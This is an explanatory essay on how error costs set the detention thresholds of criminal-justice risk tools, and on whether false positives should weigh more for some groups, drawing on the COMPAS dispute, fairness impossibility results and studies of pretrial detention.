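# Weighting false positives differently by group in criminal-justice risk assessment

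## What does a risk classifier decide, and how do error costs set its threshold?

A risk score in criminal justice estimates the probability that a person will be rearrested, or will miss a court date, if released. A clerk or a computer program calculates it from facts such as age, earlier convictions and the current charge, and an official consults it when deciding whether to detain, supervise or release that person. To classify people by their scores, someone has to choose a threshold at or above which a person counts as high risk and gets harsher treatment. Lowering the threshold flags more people who would have done no harm, while raising it leads to the release of more people who go on to commit crimes. Any threshold therefore implies a relative weight for the two kinds of mistake, whether or not the people who chose it had one in mind. Some writers on fairness have suggested that this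 weight should depend partly on a person's group, because a wrong flag may do more damage to members of some groups than of others. This would change one term in the calculation that sets the threshold.

### Where officials use risk scores

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) traces statistical risk assessment to parole decisions in the 1920s. The justice system now uses it at most points where it decides what to do with a person. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department survey of state practice, covers pretrial release, jail, prison, release, parole and probation. Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that judges in nine states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, were also given risk scores during sentencing.

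The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is the most widely used pretrial risk instrument in the United States. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of new criminal activity, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. New Mexico began using the PSA in one county in 2017 and had it in 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study for the state's courts. Other courts use the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, the Ohio Risk Assessment System, the commercial product COMPAS, or a tool built by their own state or county.

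Federal prisons use PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, which the Justice Department developed to carry out the First Step Act of 2018. Under the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a policy dated May 7, PATTERN remains in force and staff rescore prisoners at regular reviews. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 141,209 federal prisoners with a PATTERN classification at the end of 2024. Of these, 55 percent were classified as minimum or low risk, 19 percent as medium and 26 percent as high.

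The consequences of a high score depend on the setting, and so does the harm done by a wrong one. For a defendant awaiting trial, a high score can mean detention, a higher bond or closer supervision. For a federal prisoner, it can mean a later release. Eligible prisoners earn time credits toward early supervised release, or toward a move to home confinement or a residential reentry center. But according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before the credits apply. About 63,500 people were at those levels at the end of 2024, though some of them were ineligible for credits anyway because of their offenses. A high score can also help a prisoner, because the Federal Bureau of Prisons treats medium or high risk as one reason to move someone up the list for a rehabilitation program.

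Officials rarely have to follow risk scores, and Severson and colleagues urge New Mexico's judges to treat the PSA as one consideration among several. But scores do influence decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an experiment in Virginia in which randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants in those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released before trial, and those released were on average less risky than defendants released by other agencies.

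### The four outcomes

Suppose a court flags everyone who scores at or above some threshold. Suppose also that it could learn how each person would behave if released, although in reality nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done. Each person then falls into one of four cells.

| | Not flagged | Flagged as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend | True negative | False positive |
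| Would reoffend | False negative | True positive |

*Machine Bias* describes a false positive and a false negative from Broward County, Florida. In the false positive, an 18-year-old who had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 out of 10 but had no new charges in the next two years. In the false negative, a 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 and later went to prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

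Three rates summarize the table. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by everyone who would not reoffend. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by everyone who would reoffend. The positive predictive value is the number of true positives divided by everyone the court flagged. Because the false positive rate and the positive predictive value have different denominators, the same mistakes can look bad for a group on one measure and unremarkable on the other.

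### From the price of an error to a threshold

Take one defendant, with probability p of reoffending if released. Write c_FP for the cost of a false positive and c_FN for the cost of a false negative, and for the moment let correct decisions cost nothing. If the court detains this person, it makes a mistake only if the person would have stayed out of trouble, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of detaining is therefore (1 − p) × c_FP. If the court releases, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Detention is the cheaper course when

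p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP.

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p × (c_FP + c_FN) > c_FP, and so

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The expression on the right is the threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio, c_FP divided by c_FN, so doubling both costs leaves it unchanged.

If the two errors count equally, the threshold is 0.50, and the court detains whoever is more likely than not to reoffend. If a false negative counts twice as much as a false positive, the threshold drops to about 0.33. If a false positive counts three times as much as a false negative, it rises to 0.75. A court that detains at a threshold t in effect weighs a false positive t / (1 − t) times as heavily as a false negative, so a court that detains at a 20 percent risk accepts up to four needless detentions to prevent one person from reoffending. *Fair prediction with disparate impact*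 (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive. The matching thresholds are 0.28 and 0.06.

The formula needs a probability, but most tools give officials a point on a scale or a label, so applying it requires looking up how often people at each score actually fail. Severson and colleagues did this for 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico districts, counting only defendants whom judges had released. About 8 percent of those in the lowest category for new criminal activity had a new arrest or charge before their case ended, against roughly 40 percent in the highest. A court that weighed the two errors equally would flag nobody on that scale, since even the top category falls short of 0.50. Treating the top category as high risk implies that a false negative is at least one and a half times as bad as a false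 positive. That may well be right, but it is a value judgment, which the label "high risk" does not make clear.

The simple formula also ignores two of the four cells. Detaining somebody who would have reoffended has costs as well, in jail beds and lost jobs and trouble for a family. The philosopher Robert Long (Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*) gives each outcome its own value, written TP, FP, TN and FN. The expected value of detaining is then p × TP + (1 − p) × FP, and that of releasing is p × FN + (1 − p) × TN. Detaining comes out ahead when

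p > (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

Here TN − FP is the loss from detaining a harmless person instead of releasing them, and TP − FN is the gain from detaining a person who would have reoffended. When TN and TP are zero, the formula reduces to the simple one. If FP is −3 and FN is −4, the simple formula gives a threshold of 3/7, about 0.43. But if detaining a person who would have reoffended also has a cost, so that TP is −1, the gain from a correct detention falls from 4 to 3 and the threshold rises to 0.50. Leaving out that cost therefore sets the threshold too low.

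Corbett-Davies and colleagues work with a special case of this, in which every detention has the same cost c, measured in crimes prevented, whether or not the person would have offended. In Long's notation, TN is 0, FN is −1, and TP and FP are both −c, so the threshold is c. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a uniform threshold then has the highest net benefit. They assume a single c because individual costs are hard to estimate, and Long allows that a group-specific threshold may be appropriate if an error costs members of one group more. Long also doubts that expected cost is all that matters, since needless detention arguably violates a right, and philosophers have no agreed way to weigh the risk of violating a right against the risk of harm.

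### Broward County and the quarrel over COMPAS

The best-known fight over these quantities concerns COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. COMPAS rates a defendant from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained two years of Broward County scores through a public records request. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out, the reporters kept the people whom the county had scored before trial, counted any new arrest within two years as recidivism (leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court), and treated every score of 5 or more as a flag. Among the 7,214 people in the resulting file were these Black and white defendants:

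| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrest rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants with no new arrest, they were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that flagged Black and white defendants were rearrested at similar rates, and pointed to the last row. Both had their numbers right. The 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants are 45 percent of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, the group ProPublica focused on. They are also 37 percent of the 2,174 Black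 defendants who were flagged, and the corresponding share for white defendants is slightly higher, at 41 percent.

Some critics thought a cutoff of 5 was too low, but ProPublica found that the racial gap in false positives grew to three to one when only scores of 8 and above were flagged.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a flaw in the data that neither side had noticed. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest, which left 998 extra recidivists in the file. Without them, the rearrest rates are 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates hardly change. The disparity in error rates therefore remains after the correction, as does the gap in rearrest rates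 behind it.

Chouldechova shows that when a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for people with no new arrest differs between two groups by that penalty times the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If a flag in Broward had meant 100 more days in custody, Black defendants with no new arrest would have served about 21 more days, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest.

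### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

Northpointe's defense of COMPAS rests on calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group. Chouldechova found COMPAS approximately calibrated by race. A small invented example shows how a calibrated score and a uniform threshold can still produce unequal error rates across groups.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each. The score has only two values, 20 percent and 60 percent, and both are accurate in both groups. The court flags everyone who scores 60 percent, which is 600 people in group A and 300 in group B.

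- In group A, 360 of the 600 flagged people reoffend and 240 do not. Of the 400 others, 80 reoffend and 320 do not. The base rate is 44 percent. Of 560 harmless people the court flagged 240, a false positive rate of 43 percent. It missed 80 of 440 reoffenders, a false negative rate of 18 percent.
- In group B, 180 of the 300 flagged people reoffend and 120 do not. Of the 700 others, 140 reoffend and 560 do not. The base rate is 32 percent. Of 680 harmless people the court flagged 120, a false positive rate of 18 percent. It missed 140 of 320 reoffenders, a false negative rate of 44 percent.

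Everyone with the same score got the same treatment, and flags were correct 60 percent of the time in both groups. Group A had the higher false positive rate because more of its members had the higher score, which produced more false positives, and because fewer of its members were harmless, so those false positives were divided by a smaller number.

Chouldechova puts the relation into one equation. With b for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates,

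FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates. In ProPublica's table, b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so the groups must also differ in PPV or at least one error rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this conflict that doesn't depend on a threshold. It uses three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score among reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score among non-reoffenders in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate of reoffending, b. That average also combines the reoffenders' average score, x, and the non-reoffenders'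 average score, y, so b = b × x + (1 − b) × y. If two groups share x and y but differ in b, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which requires perfect prediction. Unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, at least one of the three conditions must fail. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

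Under a calibrated score and a uniform threshold, the group with the higher base rate need not have the higher false positive rate, although Long states that it must. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, attribute differences in error rates to the whole distribution of risk within each group, and the base rate is only the average of that distribution. Suppose everyone in one group has a 45 percent risk, while in another group 30 people in 100 have a 60 percent risk and the rest have none. At a threshold of 50 percent, the court flags nobody in the first group, whose base rate is 45 percent. In the second group, whose base rate is 18 percent, it wrongly flags 12 of every 82 people who would not reoffend. Long's rule does hold in Broward County, where white defendants clustered at the low end of the COMPAS scale and Black defendants were spread evenly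 along it.

Given score distributions like Broward's, a court that wanted equal false positive rates would have to hold Black defendants to a higher threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Assigning different error costs to each group would also lead to unequal thresholds, but generally at different values, because the formula for the cost-based threshold, c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), does not include the base rate.

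Calibration can also fail, so that the same score corresponds to different probabilities of rearrest in different groups. ProPublica found that 61 percent of men whom COMPAS rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, against 48 percent of women with the same rating. With equal error costs, the threshold is 0.50, so the men should count as high risk and the women should not. PATTERN has separate models and cut points for women and men, which GAO attributes to differences in their risks. Separate cut points can apply the same probability threshold to both sexes, so they need not imply that an error costs more for one than the other.

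### Rearrest is not reoffending

All of these figures count arrests. PATTERN's measure of general recidivism is any arrest or return to federal custody, and New Mexico's is any new arrest or charge. Arrest records miss crimes that police never learn about and include people who did nothing. These errors matter more because they don't fall evenly on everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offense often face different odds of arrest, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use.

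Suppose that 40 percent of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30 percent and 20 percent. A score could be perfectly calibrated to arrests, and so pass a calibration check against arrest data, yet still overstate the risk of the heavily policed group relative to the other. If the score gave each person their group's recorded rate, a court with a detention threshold of 0.25 would detain everyone in the heavily policed group and release everyone in the other, although the two groups reoffend equally often. Long thinks COMPAS is plausibly miscalibrated in this way whenever a judge reads its score as a chance of reoffending.

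The usual remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, where researchers believe the distortion is smaller. But violent arrests are rare, and the tools predict them badly. Of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20 percent later did so by ProPublica's count, and the true share is probably lower, since Barenstein found the same surplus of recidivists in the violent-crime file. At 20 percent, detaining everyone flagged is better than releasing them only if a false negative is more than four times as bad as a false positive.

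## Why might a false positive deserve more weight for some groups?

A ratio such as four to one treats every false positive as equally bad, but the damage varies. One harmless defendant might spend a week in jail and return to the same job, while another loses the job, pleads guilty to get out, and ends up with a conviction that lengthens a later sentence. If the second outcome is more common in one group than in others, a single weight for all false positives is too low for that group.

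### The argument step by step

The case for giving false positives more weight in some groups has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A threshold expresses how officials weigh a false positive against a false negative.
2. Equal harms deserve equal weight, whoever suffers them, and a greater harm deserves more.
3. A false positive does more harm to members of one group, because later penalties fall harder on them.
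4. Officials should therefore give a false positive more weight for that group, which means giving the group a higher threshold.

Long comes closest to stating this argument in full. Long holds that a uniform threshold is right if errors are equally bad for everyone, and that a group-specific one can be "justified and even required" if they are not. Long's example is pretrial detention, which is probably worse for Black defendants and Black communities, although Long doesn't explain why or estimate how much worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention only as a hypothetical that detaining Black defendants may do society more harm. The argument is compatible with the proof that a uniform threshold is best, because the proof assumes that every detention does the same amount of harm and the argument is that some do more.

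Under the threshold formula, c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), a court that regards a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive would set its threshold at 0.25. If a false positive does 1.5 times as much harm to members of one group, the threshold for that group rises to 0.33. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.40. In either case, the court would release a member of that group who had a 30 percent risk and detain someone outside the group with the same risk. This unequal treatment is the most obvious objection to weighting false positives differently by group.

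Evidence that one group faces harsher later penalties does not by itself show that its false positives deserve more weight. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false positive to the harm from a false negative, so the harm from a false negative must not have grown to the same degree. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that victims of violent crime usually know the offender, so detaining a dangerous defendant mostly protects people in the defendant's own community. Crime may also do more damage in a community where victims have less money and worse medical care, which would bring the threshold back down.

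The extra penalty also has to result from the flag. Suppose that members of group A serve 24 months if the court flags them and 18 if it does not, while members of group B serve 18 and 12. Group A serves longer either way, but a false positive adds six months in both groups. If group A's figures were 24 and 12, a false positive would add twice as much time for its members as for group B's.

### Three reasons to weigh the harm

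People could accept the argument for different moral reasons, and these do not always lead to the same threshold.

The simplest reason is equal concern. A month in prison is as bad for one person as for another, so a mistake that leads to two extra months should count twice as much as a mistake that leads to one. Group membership matters only because it helps identify people whom a mistake is likely to harm more. Veterans or single parents would have the same claim to extra weight if their figures were similar.

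A narrower reason is that a decision can compound an earlier injustice, which Deborah Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) counts against making it. A decision compounds an injustice when the decision-maker takes the injustice, or its immediate results, as a reason for the decision and thereby deepens the harm. An insurer that charges a battered woman more for life insurance, because such women are more likely to die within the year, may have the statistics right, but the higher premium adds to the harm of the abuse. An employer does something similar by rejecting an applicant for poor skills that came from an unjustly underfunded school. Hellman applies the principle to private bodies as well as governments, and accepts that other considerations can outweigh it.

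The principle applies most directly when a risk score draws on the results of an injustice. Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the example of a parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner because victims of abuse reoffend more often. Harsher later penalties come after the score, so covering them requires extending the principle beyond the examples of the insurer, the employer and the parole board. Under this extension, a state that knows its later decisions will be unjust to some defendants should take more care about exposing those defendants to them. This duty seems, if anything, stronger than the insurer's, because the state is responsible for both the flag and the penalty that follows.

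Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that some of the intuitive appeal of Hellman's version of the principle comes from a separate duty of proportionality. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen finds several problems that call for amending the principle.

The remaining reason is priority for people who are already badly off, since a given harm arguably matters more the worse the victim's life already is. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and neglect those of disadvantaged groups. Priority weighting would partly address this objection, because the weight of an error would depend on how badly off the person harmed already was.

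All three reasons support giving false positives more weight for a poor minority when courts unjustly punish its members more harshly after a flag. They do not all support it when the harsher penalty is deserved. Suppose a law doubles the sentence for a third felony. The hardship of pretrial detention leads some defendants to plead guilty, so a needless detention adds more prison time for a guilty defendant with two earlier felonies than for a guilty first offender. Equal concern still supports more weight because of the extra time, unless one thinks that deserved suffering matters less. But the concern about compounding injustice does not apply if the law is just. The table adds two more cases.

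| After a flag... | Equal concern | Not compounding injustice | Priority for the worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts unjustly punish a poor minority more harshly | More weight | More weight | More weight |
| Repeat offenders get longer sentences that they deserve | More weight, unless desert reduces it | No extra weight | Only if they are worse off |
| Two groups get the same extra penalty, and one is much poorer | No extra weight | Only if the flag relies on and deepens an injustice | More weight |
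| Well-paid professionals lose a license and a career | More weight | No extra weight | No extra weight |

The last row is awkward for equal concern. Few people would want a court to be slower to detain a surgeon than a cleaner with the same risk because the surgeon has more to lose. Anyone who rejects this but still wants to give more weight to false positives in a group that faces harsher penalties is probably also relying on injustice or priority. But neither of those determines how large the extra weight should be. Equal concern requires only measuring the two harms, while priority also requires deciding how much more a month in prison matters when it happens to a poor person.

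### Whose costs count

Detention also affects people other than the defendant. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), the legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes judging a risk tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority over time. This means weighing the crimes that detention prevents against its harms, including those to the detained person, to children and other relatives, and to neighbors whom the public comes to regard as likely criminals. Huq assumes that most of the benefit of preventing crime goes to the same group, because so much violent crime takes place between people of the same race. He may overestimate this overlap, since Hellman cites federal figures for 2012 to 2015 in which only 51 percent of violent victimizations occurred within a single race or ethnic group, though most murders did.

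If the threshold is so low that the court detains nearly everyone in the minority group, some of those people pose too little risk to justify the harm their detention does to the group. The court should raise the threshold until detaining one more person would do the group exactly as much harm as good.

For serious violent crime, Huq expects the break-even point to be the same for every group, because the direct costs and benefits should not differ by race and the damage to families and neighborhoods is tiny compared with the harm of a murder or an armed robbery. For lesser crimes, such as public order offenses, Huq thinks this wider damage is about as large as the direct costs and benefits and falls harder on Black families and communities. That raises the break-even point for Black defendants, so their threshold should be higher too. Huq's test would therefore keep a uniform threshold for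 tools that predict serious violence but not for tools that predict minor crime.

Huq gives no figures for any of this, and concedes that measuring the wider harms would be a massive task. The claim that these harms are negligible beside serious violence looks doubtful when the threshold for detention is low. At a 20 percent risk, a court detains five people to prevent one crime, and the damage to all five families should be weighed against that crime.

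Huq also disagrees with the idea that false positives are what matters. Detaining a person who would have reoffended takes a parent away from children just as surely, and does as much to reinforce beliefs about Black criminality. This changes the arithmetic. Let s be the extra cost of detaining a member of the group. If the extra cost applies only to false positives, the threshold becomes

(c_FP + s) / (c_FP + s + c_FN).

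If it applies to every detention, the gain from a correct detention shrinks by s as well, and the threshold becomes

(c_FP + s) / (c_FP + c_FN).

With c_FP at 1, c_FN at 3 and s at 0.5, the first formula gives a threshold of 0.33 and the second gives 0.375. So if Huq is right about true positives, counting only the harm to false positives understates the case for a higher threshold. Someone who gives harm to would-be offenders some weight, but less, would set a threshold between the two.

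Hellman rejects Huq's test as a measure of fairness. She imagines an exam that often gives low grades to men who know the material. Low-skilled men who never took the exam benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that does not make the exam fair to men. In the same way, she argues, safer streets for other Black residents cannot make up for unfair treatment of the Black defendants whom a tool scores. This is a good reply if the subject is fairness among the people scored. It has less force against Huq's method for choosing a threshold, because every threshold detains some people for the benefit of others, and the weight given to a false negative already includes the harm to those others.

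Long leaves open whose interests may count in setting a group-specific threshold. On one view, only effects on defendants count, which would rule out detaining irritating people more readily on the grounds that fewer people would miss them. On another, effects on everybody count. On a third, effects on other people count only if those people belong to the defendant's group.

### Why base rates play no part

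Long points out that the argument from unequal harm depends only on how much harm errors cause, not on how often each group reoffends. Error-rate parity is a separate requirement, and it can conflict with weighting errors by the harm they cause.

Weighting false positives by the harm they do can create a gap in false positive rates between groups with identical risks. Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, with 400 at 20 percent risk, 300 at 40 percent and 300 at 60 percent. Under a uniform threshold of 0.33, the court flags everyone at 40 or 60 percent, and the false positive rate is 48 percent in both groups. Now suppose that a false positive does twice as much harm in one group. That group's threshold rises to 0.50, the court flags only its members at 60 percent, and its false positive rate falls to 19 percent.

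Equalizing false positive rates and weighting false positives by harm can require opposite changes to the threshold. Women reoffend less often than men, so a uniform threshold will usually give them a lower false positive rate, and equalizing the rates would mean lowering the threshold for women. But if needless detention does more harm to women, perhaps because more of them are raising children alone, the argument from harm supports raising it. In Broward County, both approaches would mean raising the threshold for Black defendants, provided that detention does harm them more. Long suspects that this agreement is part of the reason error-rate parity came to seem important.

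Long rejects parity in false positive rates altogether, mainly because of an example about grading. A teacher's B grades are right 80 percent of the time in each of two class sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 in Section 2, of which 4 are. So 10 percent of the students who deserved an A in Section 1 wrongly got a B, compared with 40 percent in Section 2. One of those four Section 2 students, whom Long names Filbert, complains that the section was treated unfairly. But Filbert's paper would have got the same grade in Section 1, so he has no reason to want a transfer, and Long concludes that the gap gives Section 2 no complaint. If the teacher had graded Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs with 3 mistakes, its false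 positive rate would still be lower, at 15 percent, but Filbert would be better off in Section 2.

The example works because Filbert's paper would be the same in either section. But a defendant's criminal record may depend on race, if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. Long answers that the score then overstates one group's risk of offending, and that officials should correct it. The argument from unequal harm meets Long's own test, because a defendant whose group faces harsher penalties after a flag has a strong reason to prefer belonging to the other group.

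Equalizing false positive rates can also have strange results. Long imagines a county that uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black recipients. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a pretrial example where the best threshold for everyone is 25 percent. Equalizing false positive rates would lower the threshold to 17 percent for white defendants, which is too strict, and raise it to 31 percent for Black defendants, which is too lenient and would expose Black communities to most of the resulting crime. They also note that the Black false positive rate would fall, without any real improvement, if prosecutors began charging more Black people with minor drug offenses. Courts would release these defendants because their risk of violence is low. The rate would fall because it is the share of people wrongly flagged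 among all those who would not commit a violent crime, and that group would have grown.

Error-rate parity has also had support outside universities. A later version of the paper, which Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote with three more authors, cites a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups.

Long allows that the false positive rate can matter indirectly. Where courts needlessly detain a large share of a community's harmless members, each further detention may do more damage than the last. A high rate would then make a false positive more harmful, and so raise the threshold for detention.

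### Lopsided errors as a warning sign

Hellman is less dismissive of error rates. She divides each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate, and calls it error ratio parity when both groups have the same ratio. In Broward County the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

A ratio like this often reflects a value judgment. Airport security searches many harmless passengers to catch one terrorist because missing a terrorist is so much worse than a needless search. Criminal trials reflect the opposite judgment, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. At first sight, the Broward figures suggest that officials applied something like the airport standard to Black defendants and the courtroom standard to white ones.

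Hellman grants that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. In the invented example of a calibrated score with two values, 20 and 60 percent, the court used one threshold for both groups and so weighed the errors identically. The ratio of the error rates was still 2.4 in the group with more high scorers and 0.4 in the other. She therefore treats a gap between the groups' ratios as a warning, which gives officials a reason to spend money on checking whether their data exaggerate one group's risk. It also gives them a reason to hesitate even when the data are accurate, because the data may reflect an earlier injustice such as bad schooling.

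Hellman still believes that officials should strike the same balance between false positives and false negatives for every group, and she reads American law as forbidding different cut points by race. But when she discusses COMPAS, she assumes that the errors do the same kind of harm to Black and white defendants. Without that assumption, "the same balance" could mean counting each error equally, which gives a uniform threshold, or counting each unit of harm equally, which gives different thresholds for different groups.

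Hellman's preferred remedy is to make false positives less harmful. She endorses the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's proposal that officials respond to a high score with support and services instead of detention. This would reduce the harm of a false positive for everyone, and probably the difference in harm between groups, though Hellman expects it to be hard to achieve politically.

### Accurate scores, adjusted thresholds

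Officials who give false positives more weight for one group could build that decision into the score or into the threshold. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a concern for equity can change how officials use a prediction, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but should not change the prediction itself. In their college admissions example, using race as an input can increase both equity and efficiency. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, where a public-spirited planner's preference for equity does not affect how the planner should train the algorithm.

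The weights affect only the threshold, not p, the chance of reoffending. Whatever weights a court chooses, it needs the best available estimate of p. If it changes its mind about the harm of a false positive, it can move the threshold and keep the score.

A court could get the same detention decisions by altering the scores. If it wanted thresholds of 0.25 for most people and 0.33 for one group, it could keep 0.25 for everyone and multiply that group's scores by three quarters. But Long points out that officials who know about the adjustment can allow for it, so it may change nothing. Officials who don't know about it would be misled about people's risk. They might also use the scores for other purposes, as federal prisons do to allot places in rehabilitation programs, so lowering a group's scores to protect it from detention could make its members less likely to get that help.

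However, adjusting the threshold does not repair a bad score. Long describes a case in which a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants. A court that detains everyone at 8 is then unknowingly detaining Black defendants at a much lower risk of rearrest. Correcting the score would restore a uniform threshold, and any extra weight for later penalties would require a further adjustment. A court that made a single adjustment for both problems could not tell how much of it corrected a prediction error and how much reflected a judgment about harm.

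## Do some groups in fact pay more for a false positive?

The argument for group-specific thresholds depends on the factual claim that a wrong flag adds more harm for members of some groups than for others. But a group that courts punish more severely on average can lose less from a wrong flag, as in these invented figures for the chance of conviction.

| | Convicted if detained | Convicted if released | Added by detention |
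|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Group B | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

Courts convict members of group A more often than members of group B, whether or not a judge has detained them, but detention raises the chance of conviction more in group B. Group B therefore has the stronger claim to a higher threshold. A group can also suffer more false positives without each one doing more harm, and the threshold formula counts only the harm from a single false positive.

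Researchers have mostly studied each consequence of a high-risk flag separately, and they seldom know which people in their data were harmless. The case that false positives harm some groups more therefore has to draw on separate studies of detention, sentences, criminal records, supervision, work and family.

### Detention and the guilty plea

Comparing detained defendants with released ones exaggerates or hides the effect of detention, because judges detain people with longer records and more serious charges. The best studies avoid this problem by comparing defendants assigned to different bail judges. Judges take turns, so which one a defendant gets is close to random, and some detain far more often than others. If the defendants who got strict judges are convicted more often, detention is the likely cause, as long as the bail judge doesn't affect the case in any other way.

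Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used this kind of assignment to study who gets detained in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They estimate that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City would remain among people with the same risk of misconduct. Black defendants there are needlessly detained more often, though how much each detention harms them is a separate question.

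*Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson 2016) covers 331,971 criminal cases in Philadelphia between 2006 and 2013. Bail hearings there lasted about a minute and were held over video before one of eight magistrates on a rotating schedule. Being held for more than three days raised the chance of conviction by 6.2 percentage points, from an average of 49 percent. Most of the increase came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted or diverted, or had their charges dropped. Detention also added 124 days to the average sentence.

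An earlier version of the same paper, from April 2016, estimates the effects of detention separately for Black and white defendants. Stevenson found similar effects for both groups and no evidence of a difference by race. Many of the separate estimates were not statistically significant because the samples were small, so Stevenson could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Criminal history seemed to matter more. Among people on their first or second arrest, detention raised the chance of conviction by 17 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for all defendants in that version.

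Stevenson's work also shows how a racial gap in punishment can arise even when each detention does equal harm. Black defendants in Philadelphia had bail only about 3 percent higher than others with similar charges and records, but they were about 4 points more likely to stay in jail, probably because they had less money. Their sentences were 14 days longer on average, and the gap shrank to 8.5 days once Stevenson took detention into account. Equal harm per detention can explain most of that 5.5-day drop, since a 4-point difference in detention multiplied by 124 extra days per detention gives about five days.

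A much larger difference by race appears in New York, and it counts against the argument for group weights. Koppel, Bergin and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes*, studied about 80,000 people arraigned there in 2016 before 63 judges. The most lenient judge detained 18 percent of defendants and the strictest detained 51 percent. They counted any detention after arraignment, however short.

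| Effect of detention on the chance of... | Black defendants | Non-Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A guilty plea | +10 points | +33 points |
| Conviction | +12 points | +33 points |
| A jail or prison sentence | +36 points | +35 points |

The difference in guilty pleas is 23 points, with a standard error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in jail and prison sentences is one point, with a standard error of about 6, so the true gap could be 10 points in either direction.

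In New York, the extra convictions caused by detention are numerous enough to account for nearly all the extra jail terms among non-Black defendants, but not among Black defendants. Most of the extra jail terms for Black defendants must therefore have gone to people whom the courts would have convicted anyway. Detention seems to have given non-Black defendants both a conviction and a jail term, and many Black defendants only the jail term, which would make a needless detention worse for the non-Black defendant.

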